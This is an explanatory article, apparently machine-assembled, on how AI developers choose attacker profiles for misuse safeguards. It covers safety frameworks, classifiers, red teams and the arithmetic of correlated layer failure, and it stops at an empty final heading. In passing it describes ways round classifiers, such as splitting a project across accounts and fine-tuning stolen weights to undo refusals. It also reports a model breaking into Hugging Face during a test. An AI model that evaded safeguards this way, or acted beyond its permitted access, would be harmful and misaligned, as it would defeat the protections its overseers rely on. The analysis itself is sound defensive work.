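# Attacker profiles in AI misuse safeguards, from novices to state programmes

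## What an attacker profile is and where it enters a safeguard

An attacker profile is the set of assumptions that a safeguard's designers make about their adversary's skill, money, time, numbers, access and persistence. For example, the designers of a bank vault assume a more skilled and better-funded thief than the designers of a bicycle lock do.

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, need profiles too. Their models answer questions and carry out tasks in biology, chemistry and computer security. The abilities that help a vaccine researcher or a network administrator could also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, so developers add safeguards against misuse. Because no safeguard stops everyone, and stricter ones tend to get in the way of more honest users, developers have to decide which attackers to design for.

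Nuclear security has a formal version of this decision, in which the assumed adversary is called a "design basis threat". The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Design Basis Threat Helps to Strengthen Physical Protection Systems* defines it as a comprehensive description of the motivation, intentions and capabilities of the adversaries against which operators design and test their protection. The description is an assumption informed by intelligence. The agency does not intend it as a statement of the threats that actually prevail, so a plant that fully protects against it can still face a worse threat.

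Under the IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*, the state assesses the threat and passes the result to the operator, who designs the physical protection based on it. The authorities revise the assessment regularly. The agency's current guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), covers computer attacks as well as physical ones. AI developers, by contrast, mostly write their own profiles, and some of their published safety policies do not name an attacker.

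### The parts of a profile

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes an attacker by six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The table lists those tiers alongside the seven parts of a profile that matter for AI safeguards.

| Part of the profile | What it covers | Zhang's scale, lowest to highest |
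| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Ability to work with AI models, and knowledge of the harmful field itself | Two rows: from typing prompts to breaking new technical ground; from no relevant knowledge to intuitive mastery |
| Money | What the attacker can buy | Under $1,000 to over $10 million |
| Time | How long the attacker can work, preparation included | Under 24 hours to over six months |
| Team | How many people take part, and how they divide the work | A single actor or tiny cluster to an institution of 100 or more |
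| Access | What the attacker can reach: the public model, a less filtered version, the model's files | No row for the model; one for equipment, from public resources to large facilities |
| Persistence | Whether the attacker goes on after refusals, failures and bans | No separate row |
| Willingness to risk being caught | What the attacker has to lose | No row |

The money tiers are based on what attackers have spent. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo about $69 million. The time tiers have a weaker basis. Zhang combines 272 American terrorism cases, in which about one attacker in five planned for ten days or less, with figures on how long hackers stay inside a network undetected. Zhang acknowledges that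 the terrorism figures measure preparation, while the hacking figures measure the attack itself.

An attacker's persistence is separate from how much time they have. Someone with a free year may still give up at the first refusal, and others may open a new account after every ban even if they have only a weekend free.

Zhang wrote mainly for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Model access probably has no row because every attacker has full access to such models. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, access can matter more than anything else in the profile. The lack of a row for willingness to be caught is harder to justify. Identity checks and stored logs deter people who have something to lose by being caught. A gang that wants to repeat its fraud next month cares a lot about whether an account carries a member's real name, but a person who expects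 to die in an attack may not. The IAEA's definition includes motivation, which could cover this difference.

### The range of attackers

The mildest attacker profile is the casual jailbreaker. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer a request it should refuse, and it is universal if the same method works on most requests in a field. A casual jailbreaker might be a bored student who finds a forum prompt that tells the model to play a character without rules, tries it for an evening and posts the result.

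A lone novice has an actual purpose and at most a basic technical background in the field concerned, though developers set that limit differently. An example is a man with a grievance, school-level chemistry and a few hundred dollars who asks a chatbot how to make a poison.

Zhang's example of a trained individual is a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training who acts alone, has less than $1,000 and can use a shared university laboratory over several months. A small expert-backed team might be five people with a rented laboratory, a million dollars and a sympathetic virologist who answers their questions. Both count as moderately skilled attackers, a class with budgets of up to a few million dollars and fewer resources than a government.

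Zhang's second example is a criminal group of five people who want to make money within a week. They have commercial hacking tools, rented servers and a budget of between $50,000 and $1 million, but they know little about any particular target.

A privileged user is a customer, contractor or employee whose access is wider or less filtered than the public's. For example, an office manager at a biotechnology firm is a privileged user if the firm's account is exempt from the developer's biology filter. A state programme is a weapons or cyber operation that a government runs or backs, such as a military laboratory with its own specialists and budget, and years to work.

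These attackers differ in skill, access and money, so they can't be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong. The office manager has almost no relevant skill but better access than the virologist. Aum Shinrikyo was a religious sect, yet its spending on sarin falls in the tier that Zhang associates with states and near-states. A developer might class both the microbiologist and the criminal group as "moderately capable", but they need different tests. Zhang suggests testing the microbiologist's case with expert participants and planning tasks, because that attacker already has the knowledge. For the criminal group, the better test is whether the model supplies missing knowledge about targets over several linked sessions.

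Attackers can also work together. The IAEA defines insiders by their authorised access, not their ability, and includes those who only help an outside adversary. A state programme that recruits the office manager gains an exemption that its own specialists could not get through skill.

### The layers between a request and an answer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the common safeguards in its report on mitigations. Few developers use every one in every product, but a request to a model on a company's servers meets them in roughly this order:

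1. Account and identity checks. The developer decides who may use the model. Some also run trusted access schemes, which give vetted users capabilities or exemptions that the public does not get.
2. A classifier on the request. This is a separate model that screens what the user has typed and blocks it if it looks harmful.
3. The model itself. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests. They can also filter hazardous material out of its training data, so that there is less for a jailbreak to bring out.
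4. A classifier on the answer, which can read the text as the model produces it and cut it off partway.
5. Monitoring and human review. Software and staff look at flagged conversations and patterns over time, and the developer may then ban the account or, in severe cases, inform the police.

Protecting the model weights is separate from this sequence. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it on their own machines. A thief sends no requests to the developer, so the developer's account checks, classifiers and monitoring no longer apply. The effects of refusal training remain in the stolen copy, but according to the Forum, further training on sometimes just dozens of harmful examples can undo them.

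Other barriers are outside the developer's control. Most leading DNA synthesis companies, for example, check orders against lists of controlled pathogens, so an attacker who has beaten all of the developer's layers may still have to get past a supplier.

The attacker profile comes in before anyone builds a layer of safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach, which begins with threat modelling. Staff work out who might cause severe harm with a model, why and by what route. From this they derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which access to the model would significantly increase an actor's power to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. The threshold depends on the actor, because a model that would greatly help an undergraduate may not help a professor at all.

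The profile matters again when testers measure how close a model is to the threshold. A model's score depends on how much effort testers put into raising it, through better prompts, extra tools or further training. Shah and colleagues want that effort to be comparable to a motivated bad actor's, though they concede that nobody has settled how much is right. Once the safeguards are in place, a red team (people who play the attacker) tries to break them. Because a real attacker might work much harder than the red team, the team gets advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the defences. A wrong guess about the attacker at the start can therefore weaken several layers at once.

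### One laboratory question, several attackers

Developers want to know how much access to their model increases an attacker's chance of causing harm. This increase is usually called uplift. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an actor's "distance to harm" as a ladder that leads up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor. The rungs are whatever helps the actor reach it, such as expertise, money, materials, premises or colleagues. Every actor starts with some rungs in place. AI can add others, and the rest stay missing. The gate's height represents only how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be.

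Suppose someone asks a model why a routine step in growing a microbe keeps failing and how to fix it. Thousands of students and technicians have honest reasons to ask this. The model gives a correct, practical answer.

The casual jailbreaker does nothing with the answer. The novice has no laboratory, suitable sample or practical training, so the answer supplies one step while most of the others are still missing. The microbiologist in Zhang's example has the laboratory, the training and several months, but cannot safely ask a supervisor for help with this project. If the failing step is the last obstacle, the answer is decisive. For the expert-backed team, its value depends on whether the virologist already knows the fix. A state programme employs people who have dealt with the same fault many times, so the answer saves them an afternoon at most.

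The limited evidence on novices suggests a gap between writing a good plan and carrying it out, as one would expect if they lack capabilities that text cannot supply. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the physical laboratory work, and the models made no significant difference to completion of the multi-stage task. Those models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

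Skilled attackers' already high success rate partly limits how much AI can help them. An attacker who succeeds 60% of the time can gain at most 40 percentage points. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives that 60% baseline for competent attackers trying to get into a network, and the experts consulted for it named the baseline as a key constraint on what AI could add. They expected useful help with debugging and adapting attack code, but disagreed about how much the most capable models would contribute.

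A weakness of the ladder picture is that it makes the rungs look interchangeable when they often aren't. In Musheno's nuclear example, a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply a centrifuge or fissile material, and no amount of further explanation makes up for that. For some attackers, a single missing item matters more than everything the model provides, though for others, like the microbiologist, the missing item is information.

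A classifier that receives only the laboratory question cannot tell these cases apart, because the microbiologist and a hospital technician may type the same words. Developers can also give it earlier conversations, a verified identity or a stated purpose. Shah and colleagues list past interactions and background information about the user among the possible inputs, and note that using them reduces privacy and adds friction. A developer that doesn't use such information has to decide in advance what kind of user to assume.

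## Which attackers the developers' frameworks name, and why

The largest AI developers set out which attackers to guard against in published safety frameworks. A framework defines capability thresholds and describes the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. For chemical and biological weapons, a threshold usually names an attacker and a harm the model would help that attacker cause. Some thresholds also include a baseline, the older tools against which the developer measures the model's help.

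Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, has two such thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also has two, called High and Critical. OpenAI released a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements. It repeats the High and Critical definitions as Tiers 2 and 3 and adds a Tier 1 below them.

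| Threshold | Attacker | What the model would help them do | Baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, lower | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None given |
| Anthropic, upper | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities | Develop and release a new agent, potentially as harmful as COVID-19 or worse, without recruiting one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
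| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Experts | Get minor help, or face lower barriers | Public information and search engines |
| OpenAI, High (Tier 2) | Novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical (Tier 3) | An expert, or no human attacker at all | Expert: develop a highly dangerous new threat. No human: the model, connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat by itself | None given |

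Both companies start with novices but define them slightly differently. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree as an example of a novice's background, which would include a civil engineer who has never handled a bacterial culture. OpenAI requires the background to be relevant, which probably excludes the engineer and includes a laboratory technician. If novices tend to fail at practical work, as the limited evidence suggests, a model could help the technician enough to reach OpenAI's threshold without helping the engineer enough to succeed.

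An earlier edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described the novice more fully. The company compared what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model against what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that this person had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. Such a novice is more dangerous than someone with a grievance and a few hundred dollars. Version 3.4 keeps the skill level but no longer specifies the time or money. In version 2.2, Anthropic also admitted that it was unsure how to choose an exact threshold, and it kept its list of worrying capabilities confidential, so outsiders couldn't work out exactly where the line was.

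The baseline also affects the result. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so everything a modern chatbot adds counts as uplift. Anthropic's upper threshold uses the AI models of 2023 as its baseline, so help those models already gave doesn't count. Because both baselines are fixed, a developer can't argue that its model adds little just because a rival recently released a similar one.

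Testing a model against a threshold that names novices doesn't necessarily involve any novices. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that the model correctly answered 78.3% of a set of questions about biological risk, on which a score of 80% indicates High capability. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct answers, to allow for ability that safety training might hide, and the score rose to 85.0%. After this adjustment the model passed the High mark on three of four evaluations, and OpenAI rated it High. These scores measure what the model knows and don't show whether a person with basic training could act on it. OpenAI cautions that the tests cover specific capabilities and don't fully examine the model's capacity for harm.

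OpenAI's framework also has no separate tier for a model that gives an expert major help with a known pathogen, although this may be what Zhang's radicalised microbiologist wants. Tier 1 includes minor help to experts, Tier 2 covers known threats but only for novices, and Tier 3 includes help that lets an expert develop a new threat. OpenAI may be assuming that a model that gives experts major help with a known pathogen would also help novices enough to reach Tier 2. That is often plausible, but not where the help is useful only to someone who already has laboratory skills.

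Anthropic's thresholds have the same gap, though its recommended safeguards partly close it. Once a model reaches the lower threshold, Anthropic wants developers to make a strong case that the model would not noticeably raise the chance of a lone user or a fairly small team causing a catastrophe. This recommendation sets no upper limit on the attackers' skill, so the safeguards should also hold against the microbiologist, even though the threshold that triggers them is based on the novice.

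At the upper threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt safeguards that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to get around reliably, but it says it cannot commit to its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It plans to extend protections "at least as strong" as the existing ones to more kinds of use, which allows for stronger protection but doesn't promise it. It also plans to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats early. OpenAI's commitment at its Critical threshold is stricter on paper, because it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

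Other developers classify attackers differently. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) refers to actors with low to medium resources. That would include the microbiologist, who has little money. The second version of Meta's Advanced AI Scaling Framework covers state and non-state actors of both high and low skill. This range leaves nobody out, but it gives testers little help in deciding which attacker to imitate.

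OpenAI's definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, and during a test another of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI (2026) had called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

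No replacement framework seems to have appeared by mid-November. The biology model released on 30 October was still rated on the existing scale, though a rewritten framework could keep the same labels. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new procedures such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The April 2025 definitions of chemical and biological attackers still appear to be in force.

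### How Anthropic's upper threshold changed

Anthropic added its upper threshold in version 2.1 of the policy, on 31 March 2025. The threshold applied to models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs" with expert teams. The uplift could come from designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing processes or dramatically lowering technical barriers. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.1 as a set of minor, clarifying updates.

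The state programme mattered less than this wording suggests. The main text treated a state programme as the attacker, but an appendix to version 2.2 used one as the standard for judging how much the model helped a weaker team. Under Anthropic's working definition, the model would have to bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

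Version 3.0 replaced the state programme with expert-backed teams on 24 February 2026. Under the present wording, introduced in version 3.3 on 26 May, the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. Its help must cover the whole process from designing the agent to dispersing it, including testing and formulation (turning the agent into a usable product).

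Anthropic writes in its changelog that version 3.3 "revises" the threshold to track the threat more closely, whereas it described the edits in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications. "Revises" is the more accurate word for the 3.3 change because it affects which models would cross the threshold.

Suppose a model lets a government laboratory produce a known nerve agent in half the time. Under version 2.1, this could have counted as a substantial acceleration of an existing process. It doesn't count now, because the agent isn't new and the model replaces no scarce specialist. A model that is excellent at designing new agents but poor at formulation might also have met the old threshold, since novel design was enough by itself. It wouldn't meet the new one, and neither would a model that makes a programme's existing specialists much more productive but can't do their work without them.

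In other ways the new threshold is easier to reach. The old working definition required a result close to that of an entire world-class state team, whereas the new one requires the model to stand in for one specialist. A private group with money and good graduates now clearly counts as an attacker, which was uncertain in the main text of version 2.1. Whether models reach the new threshold sooner than they would have reached the old one depends on how they improve. They would have reached the old one sooner if they mainly speed up work that skilled people already do, but may reach the new one sooner if they acquire rare expertise first.

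The revision gives testers a more definite question. They can ask whether a given team could manage without the specialist, whereas "substantial uplift" has no obvious unit. Nobody can safely run the full experiment, so the answer will still depend on partial tests and judgment. In explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) conceded that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it.

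### The reasons for starting with novices

The frameworks name novices mainly because there are many of them. In version 2.2, Anthropic justified the lower threshold by arguing that a model of this kind could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause such damage. OpenAI similarly associates its High threshold with more frequent chemical and biological terrorism by non-state actors. This reasoning makes sense, because attacks become more likely if many more people can carry them out and some of them want to. But neither company estimates in its framework how many novices would try, and the number of science graduates is a poor guide to that.

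A made-up example shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose 1,000 novices would make a serious attempt, and a model raises each one's chance of success from almost nothing to 1%. That adds about ten successful attacks. Suppose 50 trained people would also try, and the same model raises their chance from 10% to 30%. That also adds ten, and the trained attackers might do more damage each time. A large number of novices is therefore a reason to protect against them, but it doesn't show that they account for most of the added risk.

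It is also unclear how capable current models have made novices. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial the company supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Anthropic therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI has likewise treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

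Anthropic's supporting reason in version 2.2 was that it saw no clear grounds to expect defences to improve enough to offset the new attackers. This is closer to an assertion than an argument, because the policy does not discuss how well particular defences, such as the screening of DNA orders, would cope with more attempts.

OpenAI has a better-developed account of what AI changes. It tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that the outcome couldn't have been achieved with the tools of 2021 at that scale, by that attacker or at that cost. This gives good reason to discount help that an attacker, such as an experienced state programme, didn't need. But it doesn't single out novices, because scale and cost count too. If AI let an expert team produce ten times as much for the same money, that would also be a net new danger.

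The claim that states have their own experts appears most directly in Anthropic's reasoning about theft. In version 2.2, Anthropic excluded state operations that specifically target the company from the scope of its security standard, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Its stated reason was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

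Anthropic tied that prediction to a check. Any model that needed the novice-level safeguards also needed a follow-up assessment to show that it was still well below the upper threshold, which at the time referred to state programmes. The reasoning applied only to models below that threshold, which Anthropic had created because it thought a stronger model might help some state programmes.

States also differ in expertise. A programme with long experience of nerve agents may have nobody who can engineer a virus, and a poorer government may lack both kinds of specialist. Anthropic's current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons no longer mention state programmes. A state programme that lacks a scarce specialist would still resemble the well-resourced team described in the upper threshold, but a developer can now conclude that a model is below the threshold without showing that it would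 give little help to a moderately resourced state.

Anthropic's remaining reason is that making models highly robust against misuse by state-level actors would probably be difficult or impossible for one company. This would apply even if states stood to gain a great deal. Anthropic said it had put in place the safeguards against attackers with relatively modest resources and expertise at reasonable cost. As evidence that protecting against state-level actors is much harder, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, according to which security against top-priority operations by the most capable institutions is "currently not possible".

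RAND's finding is about the theft of model weights. It doesn't show that a company can't stop a state programme from misusing a model through an ordinary account, where the attacker still has to get past classifiers and monitoring, or that it can't protect against attackers between the novice and the state. A private team with a few million dollars and several PhDs is much weaker than a major intelligence service, so the difficulty of stopping states is a poor reason not to protect against such a team. Anthropic would need separate evidence about what stronger protection would cost.

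Anthropic also argues that if one developer pauses to build strong safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. This argument could justify limiting what one company promises to do alone, but it applies to every kind of attacker, so it can't explain why protection should begin with novices.

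Both companies' thresholds also assume that models will help novices with known weapons before they help experts create new ones. Neither framework defends this assumption at any length. It is reasonable, since known methods are in the scientific literature. But in OpenAI's Tier 1, experts get some help before novices get enough to matter. If that help grows steadily, experts working with known agents could gain a lot before a model reaches either company's first threshold.

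### What regulators require

Governments have begun to require safety frameworks from developers. Anthropic points to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to serve as both the document that California's law requires and the company's public summary under the EU code.

In that document, OpenAI defines the chemical and biological risk as lowering the barriers to entry for "malicious actors" or increasing the impact they can achieve. Lower barriers matter most for novices, and greater impact can come from experts. The definition doesn't specify the actors' training, budget or time, but OpenAI's tiers specify their skill levels. The EU code is more specific about security. Developers who follow it state which threat actors their security measures should stop, including insiders and non-state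 outsiders.

Rules can also influence the choice of attacker through the amount of harm they cover. In its legal document, OpenAI includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that kills 60 people generally takes less skill and material than one that kills thousands, so the lower bar should bring less capable attackers into consideration. But OpenAI defines the novice threshold in the same words in both documents and attaches no number of deaths to the "known biological or chemical threats" that the novice might create.

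This leaves AI developers with far more discretion than the operator of a nuclear plant. Anthropic can change the attacker in its policy with its own board's approval, after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and it must publish the change. It revised the upper threshold twice in the fourteen months after introducing it. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

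## How one assumption about the attacker sets every layer

Once a developer's framework names novices as the attackers to guard against, the developer rarely has to make that decision again. The people who test the model, train it, monitor its users and protect its servers can all use the same threat model, so a wrong assumption about the attacker can weaken both a defence and the test that should have exposed the weakness.

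The example below follows an imaginary developer that assumes only novices will try to misuse its model for biological weapons. Real companies are named where their practices are known.

### From the capability tests to the model weights

Google builds its early-warning tests around the risk scenarios identified in its threat modelling (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). If the scenario features a novice, testers check whether the model can explain basic steps and correct a beginner's errors, and they recruit untrained people for trials. If it features an expert, they check whether the model can find the flaw in a competent scientist's plan, and they recruit people with doctorates. The scoring also depends on the attacker. Zhang asks whether a test should count a success in any of five attempts or in any of a hundred, since allowing a hundred assumes an attacker with more time and money.

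The imaginary developer also uses the capability test to decide whether it needs the other layers at all. Google treats a model that reaches none of its capability levels as an acceptable risk, although it applies some safeguards before a model reaches one. A model that mainly helps experts could pass a test designed around novices, and the developer might then release it without any special protection.

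If the model fails the test, the developer trains it to refuse. A team that pictures a novice writes the requests a novice would make, such as a plain question about how to produce a named pathogen. An expert is more likely to ask a narrow technical question, like the earlier one about growing a microbe. The developer may let the model answer such questions to avoid obstructing honest scientists. That is reasonable if the attackers are novices, but not if they include an expert who needs only that answer.

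The classifier can end up with the same boundary. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, as the Frontier Model Forum describes them, learn from artificial examples that a model generates from written rules about what is permitted and what is restricted. If the rules permit narrow technical questions, more examples won't teach the classifier to block them. To catch experts, the developer would need examples of long technical conversations and of projects split into harmless-looking parts. The Forum warns that splitting a request, or spreading it over several accounts, can defeat classifiers made by prompting a language model. Dividing a project well takes knowledge of the field, so this weakness matters more with expert attackers.

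Next, the developer hires a red team. To imitate novices, the developer can use people with no scientific training, give them a few days and public jailbreaks, and count only a complete set of instructions as a breach. To imitate experts, it needs biologists working with skilled jailbreakers, probably for weeks, and may count a single useful correction as a breach. Even with full knowledge of the defences, an untrained tester may not recognise which answer an expert would find valuable.

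After release, the developer has to decide how many flagged conversations lead to a ban. If the limit is five in a month, novices who keep asking obvious questions will soon be banned, while a student who asks one odd question will keep their account. An expert who needs only two answers may never be banned. Banning everyone after one flag would catch more experts but also many honest users, so a developer worried about experts might instead have a specialist review even a single flagged conversation on an advanced topic.

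The assumption also affects how quickly the developer must fix a hole in its safeguards. A novice who finds a jailbreak still has months of work ahead and will need to ask more questions, so a fix within two weeks interrupts most projects. An expert who is missing one step can get the answer in an afternoon. A fix the next day is too late, and the developer then has to search its old logs for people who used the hole. Novices sometimes require the faster fix, because thousands of them can copy a jailbreak from a public forum within a day. This is a reason to fix published holes within hours.

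One developer, Google, has explicitly linked its protection of model weights to an assumption about who would benefit from the model's answers. Zhang quotes the September 2025 version of Google's framework, in which the company argued that the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain most from help with such weapons were unlikely to pose a substantial theft threat at the level of RAND's third category of attackers, which covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. This inference is weaker if the attacker is a team with a few million dollars, because the team could pay hackers or bribe an employee. Google has since changed its position on security. A newsletter's summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, lists a higher security standard for misuse among the changes of April 2026, although the weapons thresholds still refer to low- to medium-resourced actors.

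### Why these layers fail together

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several safeguards fail from one shared cause. Such failures undermine the usual case for having many layers, which assumes that the layers fail independently. If they do, the chance that all of them miss an attack is the product of their individual chances of missing it (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten layers that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same conditions. The paper is about techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm, not about human misuse, but the arithmetic is the same.

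In this example with invented numbers, a developer has three layers, each of which stops 90% of novices and 20% of experts. Of every 1,000 attackers, 950 are novices and 50 are experts. The last column shows how many attackers the developer would expect to get through if it knew only each layer's average performance and assumed the layers fail independently.

| Attackers remaining | Novices | Experts | True total | Total predicted by independence |
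| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before any layer | 950 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After one layer | 95 | 40 | 135 | 135 |
| After two layers | 9.5 | 32 | 41.5 | 18.2 |
| After three layers | 0.95 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 2.5 |
| After a fourth layer of the same kind | 0.1 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 0.3 |

Each layer on its own misses 13.5% of attackers, and 2.66% get through all three. That is about eleven times the 0.25% expected if the layers failed independently. Experts make up 96% of those who get through.

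The developer could make this mistake even if every measurement were correct. Each layer stops 86.5% of a typical mix of attackers, but the second layer doesn't face a typical mix, because the first has already removed most of the novices. Experts make up 5% of those who reach the first layer, 30% of those who reach the second and 77% of those who reach the third. A fourth layer of the same kind would reduce the total only from 26.6 to 20.6. The forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* similarly warns that many weak defences tend to fail together against adversaries as strong as a nation state.

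The layers in the example already share no software, data or staff, so separating the teams that build them would not help if every team still pictured a novice attacker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which different people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training made similar mistakes on the hard parts. Some overlap between the layers' failures would remain even if the teams had different attackers in mind, since experts are harder to stop in general. The shared assumption increases that overlap because it leaves no layer particularly good at stopping experts.

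### The general formula

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, worked out the mathematics for systems that detect intruders on a computer network. Extended to any number of layers, and assuming that layers fail independently within each class of attacker, it is:

Chance of passing every layer = Σ s(c) × m₁(c) × m₂(c) × … × mₙ(c)

The sum runs over the classes of attacker. For each class c, s(c) is its share of all attackers, m₁(c) is the fraction of that class that the first layer misses, and so on. In the example, multiplying the miss rates within each class and then averaging over the classes gives 0.95 × 0.1³ + 0.05 × 0.8³, or 2.66%. The mistaken calculation averages each layer's miss rate over the classes first and then multiplies the averages, which gives (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.8)³, or 0.25%.

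For two layers, the gap between the two answers is exactly the covariance of their miss rates, which measures how much the layers tend to be weak against the same attackers. After two layers in the example, the product of the averages is 1.8%, the covariance adds 2.3 percentage points, and about 4.15% get through. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some experiments on software faults the covariance was much larger than the product. The covariance can also be negative, if each layer is strong where the other is weak, and then the pair does better than independence predicts. That is the reason for aiming different layers at different attackers.

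Even 2.66% may be too low, because experts differ in skill, and one who gets past the first layer may be especially good at getting past the rest. Without the assumption of independence within classes, the formula still gives an upper limit, which is the best layer's miss rate for each class, averaged over the classes. In the example, all the layers are equally good, so the limit is 13.5%, the same as the miss rate of a single layer.

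### What experiments have found

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how often language-model safeguards fail together. They noted that earlier security research had not measured this for any pair of these safeguards. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected open model, and attacked them with an automated search that was given the identity of the defence it faced. They used 100 harmful requests from a standard test set.

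One of the seven safeguards, a separate classifier, blocked nearly everything, so the informative result comes from the other six. The strongest of these let through 65% of the attack's requests when used alone. With all six in place, 57% still got through. Multiplying their separate miss rates, which were mostly a little over 70%, predicts roughly 14%. Counting only the requests that had beaten every safeguard separately gave a better estimate, 47%, but it was still too low. The same method also gave too low an estimate for Llama-2, a better-protected model, predicting 1.3% when the measured rate was 6.3%.

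Much of the overlap came from differences in how hard it was to get the unprotected model to answer each request. Controlling for this removed 71% of the association between pairs of safeguards, excluding the strong classifier. The formula works the same way if its classes are easy and hard requests instead of novices and experts. But the experiment did not compare human attackers of different skill, so it supports the mechanism but gives little evidence of how large the effect would be for novices and experts. The models are also old and much weaker than current ones.

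The strong classifier provides more direct evidence that a layer's quality depends on the attacker. It let through 3% of requests under the original attack. It let through 19% when Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a method in which another model rewrote its own prompts, even though the new attack had about a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer that tested only against the original attack would have recorded a 3% miss rate.

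### The data a developer would need

To use the formula, a developer needs the share of attackers in each class and each layer's miss rate for each class. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detection systems by category of attack, not on an average mixture, and the same advice applies here. To measure the expert miss rates, the developer has to recruit expert testers, who should attack the layers both one at a time and all together. The combined test measures joint failure directly, so it doesn't assume that the layers fail independently within a class.

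The share of each attacker type is harder to estimate, because a developer's records mostly contain the attackers it has caught. In the example, the three layers stop about 973 attackers, of whom 24 are experts. A developer that estimated the mix from these cases would put experts at 2.5%, half the true figure. The Forum suggests asking specialists to estimate the distribution through surveys or structured forecasts, which avoids this bias but relies on opinion rather than data. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm from weapons scenarios highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking.

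A developer can still calculate with ranges. If experts are only one attacker in a thousand, the true figure in the example is 0.15% and assuming independence gives 0.10%, a small error. If they are one in a hundred, the true figure is 0.61% and assuming independence gives 0.12%. *Estimating worst case failure dependency with partial knowledge of the difficulty function*, by Bishop and Strigini, addresses a related problem in software, where engineers only partly know which inputs are difficult and want to know how bad joint failure could be.

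### When it makes sense to start with weak attackers

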